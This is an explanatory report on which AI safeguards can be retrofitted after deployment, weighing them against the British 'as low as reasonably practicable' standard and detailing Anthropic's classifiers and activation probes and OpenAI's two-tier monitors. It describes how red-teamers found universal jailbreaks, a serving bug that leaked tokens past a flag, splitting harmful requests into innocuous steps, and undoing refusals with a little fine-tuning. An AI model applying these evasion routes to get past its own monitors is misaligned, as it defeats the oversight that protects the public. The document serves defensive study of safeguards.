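# Which AI safeguards can be added after deployment and which require retraining

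## How a deployed model is built and served, and what the duty to reduce risk asks

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and give the public access to them through chat applications and through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. The industry calls the most capable ones frontier models. They can write working software and explain advanced chemistry. Developers add safeguards because the same abilities could help someone break into a network or make a poison.

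A model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds to an input. The rest of the service includes the software that receives requests, the rules about who may send them and the staff who investigate abuse. A system-level safeguard is a protective measure in these surroundings, while a weight-level safeguard is one the developer builds into the model by training or altering the weights. The difference matters most when the developer learns of a new danger after the model is already serving users. Engineers can change the surrounding software while the service runs. But they cannot remove an ability from the weights by hand, because nobody can yet reliably identify the numbers that hold it, so they have to train the model further or train a new one from scratch.

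Adding a safeguard to a model already in service is a retrofit, like installing sprinklers in an old building. British safety law has long applied to retrofits. Its general standard requires whoever is responsible for a risk to reduce it to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), in an old coal mine as well as a new reactor. Whether the standard requires a further precaution depends on what it would cost and how much risk it would remove. What the standard could require of an AI developer therefore depends on how a model is made and served.

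### The path of one request

A pharmacology student might ask a chat service how a nerve agent acts on the body and why the antidote works. This is ordinary coursework, but someone planning a poisoning could ask the same question.

The earliest safeguards can apply at the account level, because the service can identify which account sent the text before any model processes it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of frontier developers, lists identity checks, geographic restrictions and tiered access among the controls at this point. An access tier is a level of access, with its own safeguards, that a developer gives to users who meet set conditions. For example, verified medical researchers working on vaccines might get a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. The student has an ordinary account and gets the ordinary restrictions.

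A classifier then checks the question. This is an automated system, usually smaller than the model it protects, that scores how harmful a request or answer is and can block it. It may also consider the earlier conversation and the account's past behaviour. The simplest version requires no training: an engineer prompts a language model to judge whether a passage contains harmful content, and the system acts on the reply. That model can be a second copy of the one being protected. If the score stays under the threshold, the serving software puts the developer's standing instructions in front of the student's question and passes both to the main model. Those instructions are also a safeguard, and the developer can rewrite them at any time.

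The model converts the text into long lists of numbers, which successive layers of weights transform until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks a fragment, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. The weights stay the same throughout, but the activations, the intermediate numbers that the layers produce, change from one request to the next.

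Refusal training and activation probes both work at this depth, but only refusal training changes the weights. It has already adjusted them so that the most probable reply to some requests is a refusal. An activation probe is a classifier that reads the activations and raises a flag when they match a pattern its trainers associated with harm. According to the Forum, probes cost little to run, add little delay, and may catch a worrying internal state even when the question and the answer both look innocent. An engineer can quickly switch a probe off, whereas overcoming a refusal habit takes more training or a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

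An output classifier can check an answer as the model generates it and stop it partway through. If the model also takes actions, such as running code or querying a database, further controls apply: a sandbox with limited network access, a cap on the rate of requests, and a rule that a person must approve certain actions. These controls matter most when the fault is in the model itself, because they limit the damage even when every check on the text has failed.

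The record of the exchange remains after the student has read the answer. Staff can review conversations that a classifier has flagged, as authorised Microsoft employees do for the company's Azure OpenAI Service, and analysts can search the logs for patterns. This review is slow and reduces users' privacy somewhat, but it can catch misuse that checks on single messages miss. A person who splits a harmful project into innocuous steps, or spreads it over several accounts, may never send one message that looks bad. A flag can lead to a blocked answer, a closed session or, in severe cases, a report to the police.

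Nearly all of these controls depend on requests passing through computers that the developer controls. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model with no account, classifier or log. Some companies that build products on open weights add their own classifiers, but the developer's only safeguards are those trained into the model. The Forum reports that training on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to remove the model's refusals.

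### How the weights come to be

Any account of a system's safety has to cover both how it was built and how it is served. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of how a developer might describe an imaginary model. The model has a trillion weights and was pretrained on web text with 10^26 arithmetic operations, then fine-tuned with human feedback to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anyone with a free online account can reach it through an API, and an AI assistant monitors activity and passes suspected violations to a member of staff. The argument that the system is safe holds only for this combination of training and service.

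Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model and, at each step, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next fragment slightly better. The model tends to learn whatever the text covers. A developer who does not want it to learn how to culture a dangerous pathogen can remove the relevant documents before training, using keyword filters or classifiers. Filtering only affects future pretraining runs, because removing documents does not change a model already trained on them.

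The Forum is cautious about how much filtering achieves. Much biological and computer-security knowledge serves defenders as well as attackers, so a thorough filter would make the model less useful to legitimate users. A model may also combine harmless information into a dangerous method, and a user can paste the missing knowledge into the prompt.

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. It does not dependably follow instructions, and it will continue instructions for making a bomb as readily as a bread recipe. Post-training, a later and shorter set of stages, shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model examples of good replies, including refusals, and adjusts the weights to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their preferences as a reward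 signal to adjust the weights further. In newer variants, another AI system compares the answers, guided by written principles. Developers usually combine these methods.

All of them change the weights set in pretraining, but by much less than pretraining did. The Forum judges that current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities in place, so a rephrased request can still get an answer when the plain request does not. A developer can train against each newly discovered trick, but too much of this training makes a model turn away legitimate questions, perhaps including the student's. Unlearning aims to go deeper than refusal training by altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or abilities. The Forum classes it as exploratory because modest further training on a small dataset may bring the lost ability back.

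At the end of post-training, the developer fixes the weights and releases them as a snapshot, a dated version that customers can keep calling. Later training produces a separate set of weights, which the developer must test and release before users can switch to it. But a change to a classifier can take effect at once for every user of the old snapshot, without requiring changes to their software.

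### What the developer must change

The Frontier Model Forum groups safeguards by what they do: some limit what a model can do, some shape its behaviour, and others detect misuse or control access. For safeguards added after deployment, it is more useful to group them by what the developer has to change, which can differ even within one of the Forum's groups. Unlearning and data filtering both limit capability, but unlearning takes a short training run on an existing model, while filtering requires training a new one. Text classifiers and activation probes both detect misuse, but a text classifier can work beside any model, while a probe works only with the model on whose activations it was trained.

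The weaknesses in the last column are ones that the Forum reports.

| What must change | Example | What the developer does to add it | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the serving software | A classifier on requests and answers | Builds or prompts a separate system and routes traffic through it | Users can split a harmful request into harmless-looking steps |
| The use made of the model's internal signals at run time | An activation probe | Trains a small classifier on the model's activations and connects it to the serving software | It generally needs retraining for each new model version |
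| The weights, by a short further training run | Refusal training | Trains the existing weights further, tests the result and releases a new snapshot | Jailbreaks can get past it, and a little harmful fine-tuning can undo it |
| The weights, by a new pretraining run | Filtering of the pretraining data | Removes documents and trains a new model from the start | It removes useful knowledge too, and a user can supply what is missing |

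The distinction between system-level safeguards and changes to the weights is a matter of degree. A developer can attach a probe to a running model without changing the model's weights, which makes the probe a system-level safeguard. But the meaning of the probe's output depends on those weights, so a new version of the model can make the probe unreliable. The Forum adds that retraining a probe is often quick, so this dependence is more an inconvenience than an obstacle. An access tier is a rule in the serving software, but it may direct users to different weights, as when a developer gives safety researchers a version with less refusal training. A custom classifier has its own weights, which someone has to train, but the model it protects stays the same. Further training of the model itself also varies in scale, from a brief fine-tuning run to one that approaches the scale of pretraining.

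The order of events in the industry's procedures also favours the safeguards at the top of the table. Under the frameworks that Forum members use, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and must strengthen its safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. By then the model has already been through pretraining, so the developer can't filter its pretraining data without discarding the model and starting again. The Forum says that some organisations forecast risks to plan safeguards ahead of time, and data filtering is the clearest case of a measure that needs such a forecast.

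According to the Forum, developers currently rely more on post-deployment measures than on limiting what a model can do, because they can implement and assess those measures more reliably. That is a reasonable technical judgement, but the Forum is an association of the companies that would have to pay for retraining, and in this case the more reliable measures are also cheaper. Applying a legal standard that compares cost with risk therefore requires assessing reliability and cost separately.

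### As low as reasonably practicable

Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a duty-holder, the person or company legally responsible for a risk, must keep reducing it until the next precaution would cost far too much for what it would achieve. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, says in *ALARP "at a glance"* that ALARP is interchangeable with "so far as is reasonably practicable", except in formal legal documents, which must use the exact words of the statute. The British government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, written for the nuclear industry (BAT is "best available techniques", an environmental standard), starts from the principle that whoever creates a risk is responsible for managing it.

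The courts worked out the meaning of "reasonably practicable" after a death in a coal mine. Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in Wales, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. A fossilised tree had left a slippery plane hidden inside the wall. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure, and the owner's only defence was to prove that this had not been reasonably practicable. The National Coal Board, the public body that ran the mines, replied that the wall had seemed firm, and that if the Board had to support this road, it would have to support every road in every mine, at a ruinous price.

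In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) the Court of Appeal rejected that defence. The Board had to price support only for the roads that needed it, and it lost as much for never working out which those were as for leaving this road unsupported. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the Board's officials had never considered whether they could support this road, although more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support.

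Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". He said the owner has to weigh the risk, before the accident, against the sacrifice that the precaution demands in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker said, as a rule of thumb, that the greater the risk, the less cost should count.

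In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a precaution is worth taking up to the point where its cost equals the harm it prevents. Under ALARP, the duty-holder may leave a measure out only when its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE, in principles written for its inspectors, calls this a bias on the side of safety and says the bias should grow with the risk. It has never set a number for "gross", though its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses the test as a ratio of costs to benefits.

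What HSE counts as sacrifice and as risk matters as much as how far the comparison favours safety. Sacrifice includes the cost of installing, running and maintaining a measure, the productivity lost to it, and any temporary shutdown needed to fit it, minus any savings it brings the duty-holder. HSE ignores whether the company can afford the measure, because otherwise a poor firm would be allowed to run a more dangerous plant than a rich one. Risk includes reasonably foreseeable danger to the public as well as to employees. HSE gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, reasoning that society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. In the Court of Appeal in 2009, Lady Justice Smith likewise read Asquith's "quantum of risk" as covering the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. Both points matter for frontier models, where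 the feared events are mostly improbable and very large.

Where several measures are reasonably practicable, HSE expects the duty-holder to adopt the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk, even if a less protective option is much cheaper.

SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, an article in a British magazine for safety professionals, criticises this reading of the law. It points out that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a prosecution, and that it predates the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, under which HSE now brings criminal cases. HSE itself acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance, that no authoritative ruling lists the factors that make a cost grossly disproportionate, and that the final decision belongs to the judges. It is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles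 in its wider framework on how much risk is tolerable. The demand for gross disproportion therefore rests on a Court of Appeal judgment, while the claim that the permitted ratio rises with the danger is HSE's extension of Tucker's remark.

The burden of proof has firmer support because it is set by statute. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, a defendant accused of failing to do what was reasonably practicable must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Within months of the Act, an MP asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution. Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975) records that the minister, Harold Walker, refused. He answered that defendants would already have considered what means were practicable as part of their duty. On that reasoning, the burden is light for a company that has considered those means and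 kept a record, and very heavy for one in the Coal Board's position.

HSE already applies this body of law to some uses of AI. The minutes of its January 2026 board meeting record that duty-holders must identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI (HSE, 2026). This applies to employers who use AI systems. It is less clear whether the duty also applies to a company that trains a frontier model and sells access to it, and for such a company ALARP is best treated as a benchmark borrowed from that law.

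### After a product enters service

The *Edwards* calculation isn't limited to the day a mine opens. The Factories Act 1961 made it explicit that the duty continues, by requiring a workplace to be "made and kept safe" so far as was reasonably practicable. Both the known risk and the cost of reducing it can also change, as people discover new hazards and once-exotic precautions become cheap. HSE therefore expects duty-holders to keep good practice under review, since new technology may make a higher standard reasonably practicable. It also warns that a practice may be universal in an industry and still not be good enough.

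Litigation over industrial deafness shows how courts date such a change. For years British employers worked to an official code that limited noise exposure to 90 decibels, averaged over a working day. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group* (2011) the UK Supreme Court considered workers whose exposure had been between 85 and 90. These passages of the judgment concern ordinary negligence, not ALARP, but they address the same problem of a tightening standard for a hazard that people already knew something about. The trial judge had found that an employer of average knowledge could rely on the code until the terms of a stricter European directive became generally known, through a consultation document of 1987. He then allowed two years to put protection in place, which made such employers liable from the start of 1990. The Court of Appeal would have allowed six to nine months. The leading judgment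 in the Supreme Court restored the two years, with the caveat that there was little evidence on the point.

The trial judge found that two of the employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, knew more than the average firm and should have begun to act at the start of 1983. The majority upheld that finding. With the same two years' grace as the other employers, they were liable from 1985, five years before the others. A frontier developer that has measured a dangerous capability in its own tests looks more like Courtaulds than like a firm relying on a published code.

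The judgment also quotes an earlier case about noise in shipyards, in which Mr Justice Mustill had to decide when employers could no longer defend doing nothing by pointing to the rest of the trade. He chose 1963, by which time the government had published a booklet on noise at work and usable ear protection was on the market. Employers who still did nothing after that year were in breach.

Some industries build the need for revision into the safety argument itself. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long used safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues construct an example safety case for an AI model that holds only while the model's abilities stay within an allowance for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding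 software, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the allowance is used up, the developer must prepare a new case. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

The continuing duty does not require everything old to meet the newest standard. HSE accepts that an existing plant that has met the ALARP test may still be more dangerous than a new one that has also met it. Adding a measure afterwards may be impractical or cost more than designing it in. Installation can also create dangers, and a plant near the end of its life has less time to benefit from the measure. For an existing plant, the comparison starts from its current state, and each possible improvement must be justified against that. For a plant still under construction, it starts from an option already known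 to be reasonably practicable, such as established good practice. HSE notes that it may be unreasonable to shut a plant down solely to fit a safeguard but reasonable to fit it during the next planned shutdown, and it expects duty-holders to use such opportunities.

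## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of how it built classifiers and attached them to its models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. Anthropic ran the tests on its own products but paid outsiders to do most of the attacking.

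### From written rules to live blocking

To build the classifiers, Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, which is two lists in ordinary English, one of content to block and one of content to allow. For chemical weapons, the first list covers obtaining, making, formulating and delivering any chemical in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes the nerve agents. The second ranges from cleaning products and school chemistry to very general statements about chemical weapons. A pharmacology student's question about how a nerve agent acts on the body falls outside every blocked topic.

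A classifier learns from labelled examples, and Anthropic generates these instead of waiting to collect thousands of genuine requests for nerve agents. A version of its model without refusal training writes requests on every topic in both lists and answers them, and another model removes any refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases the results and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Outside contractors supply harmless requests, so the training doesn't use customers' conversations. Because the examples are generated from the lists, a developer who learns of a new danger can edit the lists and generate a new training set.

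Anthropic then fine-tunes a language model on these examples. A fine-tuned classifier costs less per check than a model that only has instructions to follow, and the developer can train out weaknesses that testers find. The 2025 system has two such classifiers. The input classifier reads the request and gives a single verdict. The output classifier gives a new score after every token (a fragment of text), estimating from the part written so far how likely the complete answer is to be harmful.

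The developer still has to choose the score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues first allowed at most an extra 0.5% of refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set looser limits of 5% on its single questions and on a set of harmless requests designed to look suspicious. They then tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

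Test conversations only approximate what customers send. Cunningham and colleagues set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and on live traffic the same classifiers refused between 0.036% and 0.073%. The live rate could as easily have been higher than 0.1%, so developers do a trial run, or shadow deployment. The classifier scores live traffic and the software records what it would have blocked, but every customer still gets the usual answer. Anthropic ran its 2026 system this way throughout December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

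When blocking is on, the user will already have seen some of an answer by the time the output classifier stops it, so Sharma and colleagues tested how harmful that text could be. They took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and, where the classifier flagged an answer, cut it off at the point where blocking would have begun. The visible part was already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

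The software connecting the classifier to the model also has to work. During Anthropic's first round of testing, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across a whole class of harmful requests. The cause was a bug that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised a flag. Cunningham and colleagues found similar bugs and concluded that security requires reliable infrastructure.

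### The 2025 system

Anthropic designed its first prototype for strength, with little regard for cost. It fine-tuned the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded. Through HackerOne, a company that runs paid programmes for finding security flaws, it invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. They had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

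The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial service, and such a low threshold for refusal makes the prototype's success against attackers less informative.

For the second version, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, wrote new rules that covered only chemical weapons, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%.

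The classifiers wrongly refused few additional customers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference of 19 conversations, which is not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues estimated from 1,000 real exchanges that the processing power needed to serve the model rose by 23.7%. The average request in those exchanges was about 19,300 tokens long, and the average answer about 600. Nearly all of the extra processing went on the requests, because chat software sends the earlier conversation and any attached documents with each new message, and the input classifier has to read all of it.

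In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to break a system of this kind online. It held for five days. On the sixth and seventh, four participants got through all eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It estimated that the people who passed at least one question had spent about 3,700 hours in total. Two conditions helped participants. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer counted, and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. Anthropic said that in ordinary service it would watch for accounts that keep triggering the classifiers and update the classifiers when someone found a gap. On this evidence, much of the protection comes from monitoring and updates, so an ALARP assessment has to count them as part of the measure.

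Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much imperfect blocking helps. They imagined a weapon that takes 50 steps to make, with a 95% chance of success at each step for someone who has full answers from an unguarded model. With the best results that any red-teamer (a person paid to attack the system) achieved against the classifiers, the chance per step falls to 77%, which makes success at all 50 steps roughly 100,000 times less likely. The calculation treats the steps as independent and gives the weapon-maker one try at each. Someone who notices a failed step can ask again, as the paper acknowledges, so the real reduction would be smaller. Even so, a person who gets half the recipe is still a long way from a weapon, which is why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

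### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2025 design scored the request and the answer separately. In further testing, Anthropic found harmful exchanges that the system let through because neither the request nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first scores the request alone, then scores the answer in the context of the request as the tokens arrive. Anthropic found that its existing input classifier already did this well, so it changed what the serving software passed to the classifier and did not need a new training method.

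Paid red-teamers attacked both designs, this time with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older design, and four of them worked on all eight questions. They found two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. One of the two worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four against the older design.

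The better protection needed 50% more compute because a Haiku-sized model now also screened the answers, replacing a smaller model.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most requests to a chat service have nothing to do with weapons, so screening each of them with a capable classifier wastes compute. In a cascade, a light classifier screens everything and passes only what it flags to a heavy classifier, which alone can refuse. A mistaken flag from the light classifier uses a little extra compute, and the customer never notices it, so the developer can give that classifier a low threshold for flagging.

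Anthropic fine-tuned its heavy classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5. The light classifier was about a third of the size and used about a third of the compute per exchange. It screened every exchange, and about 10% of traffic went on to the heavy classifier, so the light classifier accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although a good part of that saving came from the newer Haiku model and better engineering.

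Red-teamers in the paid programme found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as before, and none of them found a jailbreak that drew answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. But a footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's figures therefore measure how well the system resists the programme's participants, who are not the strongest attackers.

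### Probes

With most of the remaining cost in the light classifier, the next saving came from replacing it with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing because the model has already computed the activations it reads. In its simplest form a probe is one line of arithmetic:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t), \qquad z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, which Anthropic takes from all of the model's layers and joins end to end. In training, the probe learns an equally long list of weights, $W$, and a single number, $b$. It multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the products and $b$ to get a raw score $z_t$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability that the exchange is harmful.

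Cunningham and colleagues compare the compute needed by a probe and by a separate classifier, using Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, as an example. A probe on the version with 27 billion weights needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of the 4-billion-weight version needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

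This simple form works poorly without two changes to its training. The first is smoothing. A single odd token can produce a high score, and in live use one high score ends the answer, so the training averages the raw scores over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Anthropic found that 16 tokens worked best. In deployment, it uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, so that the software has to store only one number between tokens.

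The other change deals with a mismatch between the labels and the task. Each training example has a single label for the whole exchange, yet the probe must give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless talk about laboratory glassware, and only one of them later turns to making a poison. Ordinary training would teach the probe that the shared opening is harmful half the time. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the penalty for each token:

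$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

In this formula, $y$ is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), $\ell$ is the standard penalty for a wrong probability, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Anthropic set $\tau$ to 1, so a token with a smoothed score of 2 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −3. In the harmful conversation, the probe can therefore score the glassware as harmless at almost no penalty, as long as its score rises when the poison appears. In the harmless conversation, any confident alarm is weighted and penalized heavily, which suits a system where one false alarm cuts off the customer's answer.

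Anthropic tested the finished probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work it had not used in training. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier and better than the light classifier from the cascade, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. It did worst when trained without either change and best when trained with both. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier did better than either alone. Their mistakes tended to be less similar than those of two separate text classifiers.

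### The combined system and its figures

The final design puts a probe in front of a classifier. The probe scores every exchange in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In the December trial, about 5.5% of traffic reached the Haiku classifier. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is close to that of running the small classifier on that 5.5%. Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

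Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems, with compute set at 100 for the design with two separate classifiers.

| System | Model it guarded | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per thousand attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
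| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is large enough that minor objections to the method don't cast doubt on it. The gain in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate from near zero to about 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the rate measured for the oldest design. Between the second and third rows, Anthropic also replaced half of the forbidden questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and began giving red-teamers sample questions with the marking scheme. These changes probably made the later systems easier to attack, which makes their results more impressive, but they also mean that the rows come from different experiments.

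The refusal figures of 0.38% in the first paper and 0.073% in the table's top row come from systems with different rules and thresholds, so the drop from one to the other is weak evidence that the design improved. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when Anthropic added classifiers with chemical-weapons rules to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, measured on 5,000 sampled conversations. The 0.073% was measured during the first week of live traffic on a later rebuild, which had rules for all four kinds of weapon, a smaller model as the output classifier and a threshold set to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat.

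The headline claim in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, is that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the old system to 0.05% with the final one. Compared with the rebuilt version of the old design, refusals fell by about a third, and the two systems in between refused slightly fewer requests than the final one. All of these rates are low, since 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests will have been real attempts at misuse, so the share of innocent customers refused is lower still.

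According to the same summary, the final system would add roughly 1% to compute if it screened the traffic to Claude Opus 4. The 3.5 in the table compares one set of classifiers with another, while the 1% compares the classifiers with the model they guard. The same classifiers would add a larger percentage to a model that uses less compute. Even so, the extra compute fell from nearly a quarter to about 1% in about a year. Under a continuing duty, this drop has the same effect as the arrival of usable ear protection in the shipyards. A developer that could cite cost as a reason not to add classifiers in early 2025 would have needed another reason a year later.

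### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a similar monitor for biological risks, with two tiers. A fast classifier decides only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, decides where the content falls in OpenAI's classification of biological threats and whether the user may see it. The most dangerous requests in that classification have hardly any legitimate use, such as getting round the screening of DNA orders. Practical help with modifying or growing a pathogen comes next, since vaccine researchers need it too, and general scientific explanation is at the harmless end. The monitor covers all traffic to the GPT-5 reasoning models and checks users' messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answers.

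OpenAI added a monitor as a second barrier because GPT-5's refusal training doesn't prevent every unsafe response. On difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates in relevant fields, the main GPT-5 reasoning model gave a safe response about 92% of the time without the monitor, leaving the monitor to catch the unsafe responses in the other 8% or so.

Anthropic's first-tier probe detects signs of misuse, while OpenAI's first-tier classifier detects a subject, such as biology. OpenAI's test is easier to get right, but it sends even students' biology homework to the tier that uses more compute, whereas Anthropic's sends only what looks suspicious.

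OpenAI can also change the rules of its second tier without retraining it. A fine-tuned classifier learns its rules in training, so changing them means generating new examples and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that instead applies a written policy when it checks content. OpenAI can therefore change the policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. It usually starts a new model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns what the risks are in practice. This approach takes more compute, and in some launches safety reasoning used up to 16% of the total. That figure covers more than weapons monitoring, so it isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%.

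By the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI was using the same two tiers for hacking as well as biology. For that launch, OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, attack its safeguards against cyber misuse. With six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't check whether the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked every serious jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. The institute's six hours and the 30 hours in Anthropic's programme aren't comparable, because the testers, the subject and the definitions of success all differ. But both results suggest that a determined expert needs at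 most days of work to get past such safeguards, unless the developer keeps repairing them.

### Moving a classifier to another model

A text classifier can work alongside any model. Anthropic has used classifiers from the Haiku family to guard Sonnet and Opus models. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the monitor it had built for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, and did not test it again, reasoning that the models inside the monitor were the same. So a developer with a working monitor can add it to an older snapshot or a new release within the same serving system.

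Skipping the tests is harder to defend. A monitor's success depends partly on the answers it has to read, and a more capable model may write answers unlike those in the monitor's training examples. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that guarded different models, reasoning that the classifier's strength affects the result much more than the model does. This reasoning gives some support to OpenAI's shortcut, but a short round of testing on the new model's own answers would show whether the monitor still works.

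A probe does not transfer in this way, because the same position in the list of activations may carry different information in another snapshot. Cunningham and colleagues developed their method on Claude Sonnet 4, but their production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a probe that read that model's activations. A developer therefore needs a separate probe for each snapshot it keeps in service.

To fit a probe to a new snapshot, the developer passes the existing training exchanges through the snapshot, records the activations and trains the probe on them. About a quarter of Anthropic's exchanges were enough, and using more did not help. Anthropic could also train several versions of a probe at once on the same activations. The developer must then set the threshold again on ordinary traffic and repeat the trial run. Updating an old snapshot that few customers still use therefore takes some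 staff time and a modest amount of compute, but the model does not have to be retrained. If that were still too much work, the developer could use a text classifier, which uses more compute for each request but does not have to be refitted to each snapshot.

### What classifiers leave uncovered

False positives affect some users more than others. An average rate of 0.05% understates the effect on chemists and biologists whose ordinary work resembles what the rules forbid. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Their improved method also refused about 1.74% of all Claude.ai traffic when it used the broader rules from the first prototype, compared with an increase of 0.38 percentage points under the chemical-weapons rules. The breadth of the rules can matter as much as the quality of the classifier. Security researchers face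 the same problem. OpenAI's outside advisers told it that much vulnerability research on systems the researcher owns or has permission to test should remain available to everyone, and that more sensitive defensive work should be reserved for verified defenders.

If a classifier's rules turn out too strict, the developer can loosen them without retraining the guarded model, as Anthropic did with the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

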